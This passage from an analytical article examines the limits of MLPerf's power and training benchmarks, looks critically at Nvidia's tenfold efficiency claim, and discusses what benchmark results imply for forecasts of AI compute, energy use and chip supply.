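These two runs are probably the smaller systems in the paper's comparison, since Firmus and SMC publish the same account of their measurements and three of the paper's authors worked at SMC. If so, going from 8 to 64 GPUs shortened the run by almost 24 minutes and used an extra 2.4 kilowatt-hours, while going from 64 to 512 shortened it by a little over 3 minutes and used about 7 more. Large training runs should lose less efficiency, because they give each chip more work between exchanges of data. Still, the cluster that sets a speed record is unlikely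 to use the least energy.

### Cooling and other energy that the tests leave out

In 2025, an audience member questioned Kanter about cooling. Kanter said that a full-system measurement includes a server's fans, so a company that chooses to run them on high gets a worse result. The listener pointed out that a data centre must also remove the heat those fans blow out, and Kanter conceded that the measurement may not include "the outermost cooling loop".

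This gap affects comparisons between machines as well as estimates of total energy. MLPerf Power counts the energy used by an air-cooled server's fans, but not the energy used by pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building that may cool a liquid-cooled server. Liquid cooling may well save energy overall, but part of its advantage in these results could come from leaving out that equipment. SMC's entries are an example, since the company measured power at the power shelves of its immersion racks.

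MLCommons says that a full understanding of efficiency requires measuring the cooling system and storage as well as the computers. But the paper it was announcing leaves cooling to future work and has no method yet for measuring separate storage servers, although it does count drives inside the compute servers.

The tests also exclude data preparation. For training, MLPerf Power counts only the energy used during the training iterations, which makes sense for comparing hardware but understates the energy used to develop a model. A company may prepare its data on thousands of ordinary processors before training starts, and the tests would count none of that energy.

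Power results are also missing for the largest systems. Training entries with power results drew up to about 500 kilowatts, while Tschand and colleagues estimate that the largest entries without them drew around 10 megawatts, 20 times as much. Cloud companies have a particular reason to be reluctant to report power, because fully reporting what their networks use could show competitors how they connect their machines.

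### Few companies submit power results

In 2025, Arya Tschand, the Harvard student who led the paper, called for ten times as many submissions so researchers could identify more trends and make more specific recommendations. Later rounds fell well short of that.

In June 2025, 20 organisations submitted 201 speed results to Training v5.0, but only Lenovo submitted power results. In the MLCommons announcement, Kanter highlighted Lenovo's entries and called energy efficiency in training "an increasingly critical issue in need of accurate measurement". Genkina pointed out in *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that, with only one submitter, nobody could compare companies' power results.

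Genkina's article also shows how easily an error can go unnoticed when there is no other result to compare it with. It reports that fine-tuning a language model on two Blackwell GPUs took 6.11 gigajoules (1,698 kilowatt-hours), about enough to heat a small home for a winter. That is some 500 times what Firmus measured with eight older GPUs in 2024. Even if a two-GPU machine drew 3 kilowatts, a generous estimate, it would take more than three weeks to use that much energy. The correct figure is almost certainly 6.11 megajoules (1.7 kilowatt-hours).

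Inference also had few power results. Lenovo submitted them for data-centre systems and GATEOverflow for edge systems in the September 2025 round, Inference v5.1, and they were the only two organisations to do so, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). When MLCommons announced Training v6.0 in June 2026, with 95 systems, it did not mention power results. This doesn't prove there were none, but MLCommons had highlighted Lenovo's a year earlier.

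There are so few entries that one company's decision about whether to take part can change the apparent trend. Energy results are also more prone to selective reporting than speed results, because a company can publish its speed results without disclosing its power consumption.

### MLPerf Endpoints and Nvidia's tenfold claim

Kanter introduced MLPerf Endpoints in March 2026 at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. In the older inference tests, the program that sends requests to the model runs on the same system as the model. In Endpoints, a separate program sends requests to a web address, as a customer's software would, so the benchmark can test a commercial cloud service as well as a machine in a laboratory. Companies can also submit results at any time and extend them later (MLCommons, 2026).

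Each system runs the test several times with different numbers of simultaneous requests. The results form a curve of throughput (tokens per second for the whole system) against interactivity (tokens per second for each user). A system usually produces more tokens in total when it serves more people, but each of them waits longer. The chart joins the measured points with steps because a sloping line could imply performance that the system never reached.

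Version 1.0, whose first results appeared in November 2026, tests AI agents on coding and office workflows. These workflows are demanding because an agent carries its history from one step to the next. A technical post by NVIDIA (2026) shows that in long sessions the median input grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The test compares the agents' tool calls with reference values and uses a separate set of programming problems to check that faster serving hasn't made the model worse.

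MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* did not list power among the measurements at launch. The design makes power hard to add, because a program that connects to a system only through a web address cannot read the system's power meter. Yet Koparkar, writing for Nvidia, announced that Vera Rubin had delivered "more than 10x generational gains in throughput per watt" over GB300.

The claim comes from the Kimi K3 test discussed above:

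| | Vera Rubin, 32 GPUs | GB300, 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power figure | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Joules per token | 2.4 | 27 |

The ratio is 11, so Nvidia's arithmetic is right, but its posts are inconsistent about what the power figures represent. Koparkar writes of throughput per watt, while Nvidia's technical post specifies "provisioned power", the power set aside for a system rather than the power it draws. A footnote to both posts calls the same figures "operating power", and neither post describes a meter reading. The round 60 kilowatts for GB300 also looks more like an allowance than a measurement. The tenfold gain most likely rests on rated power, a kind of figure that Nvidia's own engineers warned against in the MLPerf Power paper, which they co-wrote.

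This could change the result considerably. With only one request per GPU, the GB300 system may have drawn much less power than its allowance. If it drew 40 kilowatts while Vera Rubin used its full 100.89, the gain would be about 7-fold. If only Vera Rubin drew less than its allowance, the gain would be larger than Nvidia claims. Provisioned power helps a data-centre owner decide how many systems a fixed electricity supply can support, but it doesn't show how much energy each token takes. Nvidia also reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across three models, so tenfold is the top of its range.

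## What do these trends imply for compute growth and AI forecasts?

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A dollar spent on chips buys only about 1.5 times as much performance each year, so most of the growth has come from companies spending more. MLPerf results can help forecast hardware progress, but they contain little about spending and almost nothing about better training methods.

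### Kanter's argument that demand for compute is "insatiable"

Early in his January 2025 talk, Kanter showed a chart from a Baidu paper in which a model's error falls as its training dataset grows. He didn't give the title, but his description fits *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). With too little data, a model can do little better than guess. Once it has enough, its error follows a power law:

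error ≈ a × D^(−b)

D is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and b sets how quickly the model learns from more examples. The curve eventually flattens at an irreducible error, which can come from mislabelled data, for example. When a listener asked for proof that irreducible error exists, Kanter answered that no person or AI can see the future, so some things stay unpredictable however much data a system gets. He thought the industry was "clearly in this power law region".

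Developers need larger models to learn from larger datasets. Training compute is roughly the product of data and model size, so it grows faster than either. Kanter concluded that the need for compute is "tremendous" and "insatiable".

The power law alone doesn't justify Kanter's word "insatiable", because it also implies diminishing returns. If b is 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) uses the same kind of curve to estimate how much data different fields would need, and finds that language needs the most because its exponents are poorer. Demand will keep growing only if each small improvement is worth its rising cost. Kanter's examples suggest why it might be. At some point as the error falls, a car goes from warning its driver about leaving the lane to steering within it, and machine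 translation goes from a joke to something he could use on the streets of Singapore.

### Where the 750-fold figure comes from

Kanter said transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, were growing 250-fold in size every two years, and the compute needed to train them was growing 750-fold. That is about 16-fold and 27-fold a year. He said the model sizes came from RISELab, a computing lab at Berkeley, and that the data were a few years old.

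In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues, also mostly from Berkeley, report the same 750-fold growth in compute from 2018 to 2022. But they put growth in model size at 410-fold, so Kanter may have used an earlier version of the data.

Those years were unusual. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the largest language models grew very quickly until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and then slowed to about fivefold a year. The estimates differ enormously over two years:

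| Estimate of training-compute growth | Period | Per year | Per two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, transformers | 2018–2022 | 27-fold | 750-fold |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | 90-fold |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5-fold | 25-fold |

GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If training compute had grown 27-fold a year from then, the largest model would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, about 150 times less. Fivefold annual growth would have given 3 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch's estimate.

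Kanter was illustrating a point rather than making a forecast, and his point still holds with the lower figure. Even on the early MLPerf test that improved most, performance rose only about 2.2-fold a year, partly because clusters got larger.

### The DeepSeek challenge

Kanter gave the talk shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with strong models that it said were cheap to train. A listener called this the elephant in the room because it challenged many assumptions about how much compute a good model needs. Kanter replied that DeepSeek had still used "a tremendous amount of compute". He thought DeepSeek had shown that developers can use compute much more efficiently with the right algorithms, tuning, architecture and optimisations.

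That seems right, but developers could use the savings either to spend less or to train a better model for the same money. Epoch AI's fivefold trend suggests they have mostly kept scaling up, though a recent change would be slow to show up in an average going back to 2020.

### What a forecaster needs, and what MLPerf supplies

A forecast of training compute can start from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × length of run

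Dividing the result by operations per dollar gives the cost, and dividing it by operations per joule gives the energy. A forecast of capabilities also needs an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how much less compute newer methods need for the same result. MLPerf covers these quantities unevenly:

| Quantity | What MLPerf results offer |
|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | The relative speed of chips on real tasks, but no prices |
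| Operations per joule | Direct measurements, but from very few companies |
| Number of chips | The size of each system entered, but not how many chips a company owns |
| Length of runs | Nothing, since the tests are far shorter than real runs |
| Algorithmic progress | Very little, since the closed division fixes the model |

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured growth. Compute would still have grown 3.5-fold a year without the gains in performance per dollar, but only about 50% a year if budgets had stayed flat.

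The supply of chips may eventually slow this growth. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. Those runs must therefore get longer or take up a growing share of the world's chips. If run lengths stayed the same, that share would double every year and be 16 times as large after four years. Epoch AI expects its scaling trends to continue through 2030, which is possible only if the largest runs take up a small enough share today.

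MLPerf is more useful for estimating the share of peak performance that chips achieve in practice. NVIDIA reports that software changes raised the training speed of its GB300 chips on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in three months, a 27% gain. A forecast based on the chip's specification sheet would have missed this gain, because peak performance stayed the same. Repeated MLPerf entries on the same hardware can reveal such gains.

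The closed division, however, holds fixed much of what Kanter credited to DeepSeek, including the design of the model, so its results can leave out a lot of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports no comparable jump in the growth of training compute, so new methods probably account for much of the difference.

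Kanter does not appear to have published a forecast of AI capabilities. He told The Forecast that he could only imagine what the next 20 or 30 years would be like. In a 2026 interview with theCUBE, he said leading labs add something new every two weeks, but he was explaining why benchmarks must change faster.

### Do MLPerf times show how fast models are growing?

IEEE Spectrum reported in 2025 that whenever MLPerf introduced a new language-model benchmark, the best training time went up. Better hardware then brought it down until the next benchmark was introduced. The magazine attributed this pattern to models growing faster than hardware was improving. Kanter said only that the benchmarks are "meant to be representative".

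The earlier results fit this pattern. The best GPT-3 time was 3.92 minutes in November 2023, while Llama 3.1 405B started at about 27 minutes. But DeepSeek-V3 did not fit it. In the June 2026 round, its first, the best time was 2.02 minutes, compared with 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B, both on 8,192 GPUs.

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The length of a test also depends on where MLCommons decides that training should start and stop. A longer or shorter initial training time is therefore weak evidence about whether models have outgrown the hardware.

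### How small the DeepSeek-V3 test is

MLCommons (2026) says the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark captures "only a small slice" of full training. Submitters start from the weights DeepSeek published, which MLCommons adjusted with 50 extra training steps because the benchmark splits text into tokens differently. They then train until the model's loss on validation text falls to 3.6.

Starting from scratch would have made the benchmark less realistic. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and early in training some experts receive far more tokens than others. In trials, this imbalance lasted for about half of the benchmark, but it would take up only a small part of a real run. With the adjusted weights, the experts are balanced for more than 98% of the test. MLCommons also requires a batch of at least 15,360 text sequences, the largest size DeepSeek used, so that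 submitters can't gain an advantage from unrealistically small batches.

The record run used about 276 accelerator-hours (8,192 GPUs × 2.02 minutes). According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, about 10,000 times as much. That ratio overstates the difference in work, because DeepSeek used Nvidia's older, slower H800 chips. At the 6,338 tokens per second that Nvidia reports for each GB300, processing DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 650,000 GPU-hours, still more than 2,000 times the benchmark run.

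A forecaster extrapolating from the benchmark should also avoid the record time, because the large cluster that set it wastes much of its capacity on such a small task. Based on NVIDIA's times, the same test on 1,024 GPUs took about 137 accelerator-hours on GB300 and 71 on Vera Rubin. The ratio between them probably carries over fairly well to real training, because MLCommons designed the test to resemble the steady state of a real run. But a test lasting minutes can't measure how much time a company loses to broken chips over several weeks, or how much compute it uses on failed experiments.

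The benchmark also leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Training v6.1 added a separate test of one such stage, reinforcement learning, using the model Qwen3.5 397B.

### Electricity demand

In April 2025, Kanter told The Forecast that data centres would grow from 1% to 2% of global energy demand in the coming years. He said this "doesn't sound like a whole lot" and was far less than transport uses, but that the world might have to double its data-centre footprint. He also expected location to be a problem, because the places with the most energy may lack the fibre-optic connections that data centres have traditionally needed. He was optimistic about efficiency. He said new data centres would be far more efficient than old ones, and that colleagues at MLCommons had found a technique that saved about 25% with no loss of performance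 or quality. In a 2026 interview with theCUBE, he added only that the race to deploy AI means more data centres and more power.

Kanter presumably meant 1% of electricity rather than of all energy. If so, his forecast now looks cautious. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. At constant full power, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, nearly 1% of the roughly 30,000 the world uses. Actual use is lower, but AI alone could plausibly add the extra percentage point within a few years.

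Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the energy for a leading training run should grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, which implies that energy grows between 2.9-fold and 4.3-fold.

Yet as of 2025, Epoch AI directly estimates that the power needed to train frontier models doubles each year. Power is energy divided by time, so longer runs could explain some of the gap. They can't easily explain all of it, because runs would have to become 1.8 times as long every year, turning a one-month run into a ten-month run within four years. The efficiency estimate may miss some gains from lower-precision arithmetic, or the trends may cover periods too different to combine.

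Doubling seems the better guide to how much power a training site will need. It is also closer to what companies are building, since the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

### One trend line or several?

Most forecasts of AI compute extend a few trends, such as peak operations per second. Shafiq and Biewer (2026) argue in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* that this is becoming unreliable. Well-optimised workloads typically use only 35% to 50% of a chip's peak, and less optimised ones as little as 10% to 20%. Chip designs are also diverging, so an operation on one chip may not do the same amount of work as an operation on another.

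Memory is their clearest example. Analysts often track the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory, which sits outside the processor. Groq builds its memory into the chip, so its bandwidth by that measure is zero. Yet the chip can move 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times as much as an Nvidia B200. The choice of measure also affects policy, because US export controls use limits on peak performance and external memory bandwidth to decide which chips need a licence.

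Shafiq and Biewer propose a separate model for each type of chip that tracks what limits the chip's design, manufacture and use. They also want to account for faster chip design. Nvidia's chief scientist says an AI tool now takes one night to adapt the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process, which used to take eight people about ten months.

Older data also support tracking more than one measure. Gholami and colleagues found that over two decades, the peak computing speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. In their tests on an ordinary processor, GPT-2 took much longer than a similarly sized BERT model to process the same length of text, despite needing a similar number of operations, because it produces text one token at a time and has to fetch far more data from memory.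 More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

A commenter named Max replied to the proposal on the LessWrong version of *The case for fine grain monitoring of AI compute advancement*. He prefers a single general measure based on information theory, which would count how much each operation reduces uncertainty about its output. He says this would also work for chips like Groq's, since they differ only in the location, amount and speed of their memory. He also asks who would benefit from the broader tracking, and warns that trying to be both deep and broad would quickly exhaust a small team.

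His practical objection seems strong for short-term forecasts. Shafiq and Biewer themselves expect GPU-like designs to remain dominant until 2028, so extending current trends may not cause large errors before then. Their case is stronger for longer forecasts, especially for inference, where memory often limits speed.

MLPerf avoids the problem of counting operations because it measures how long a system takes to finish a task, whatever the chip's design. However, its results can show a shift to new designs only if the makers of those chips submit entries, and about 80% of the closed-division entries in Training v6.1 ran on NVIDIA platforms.
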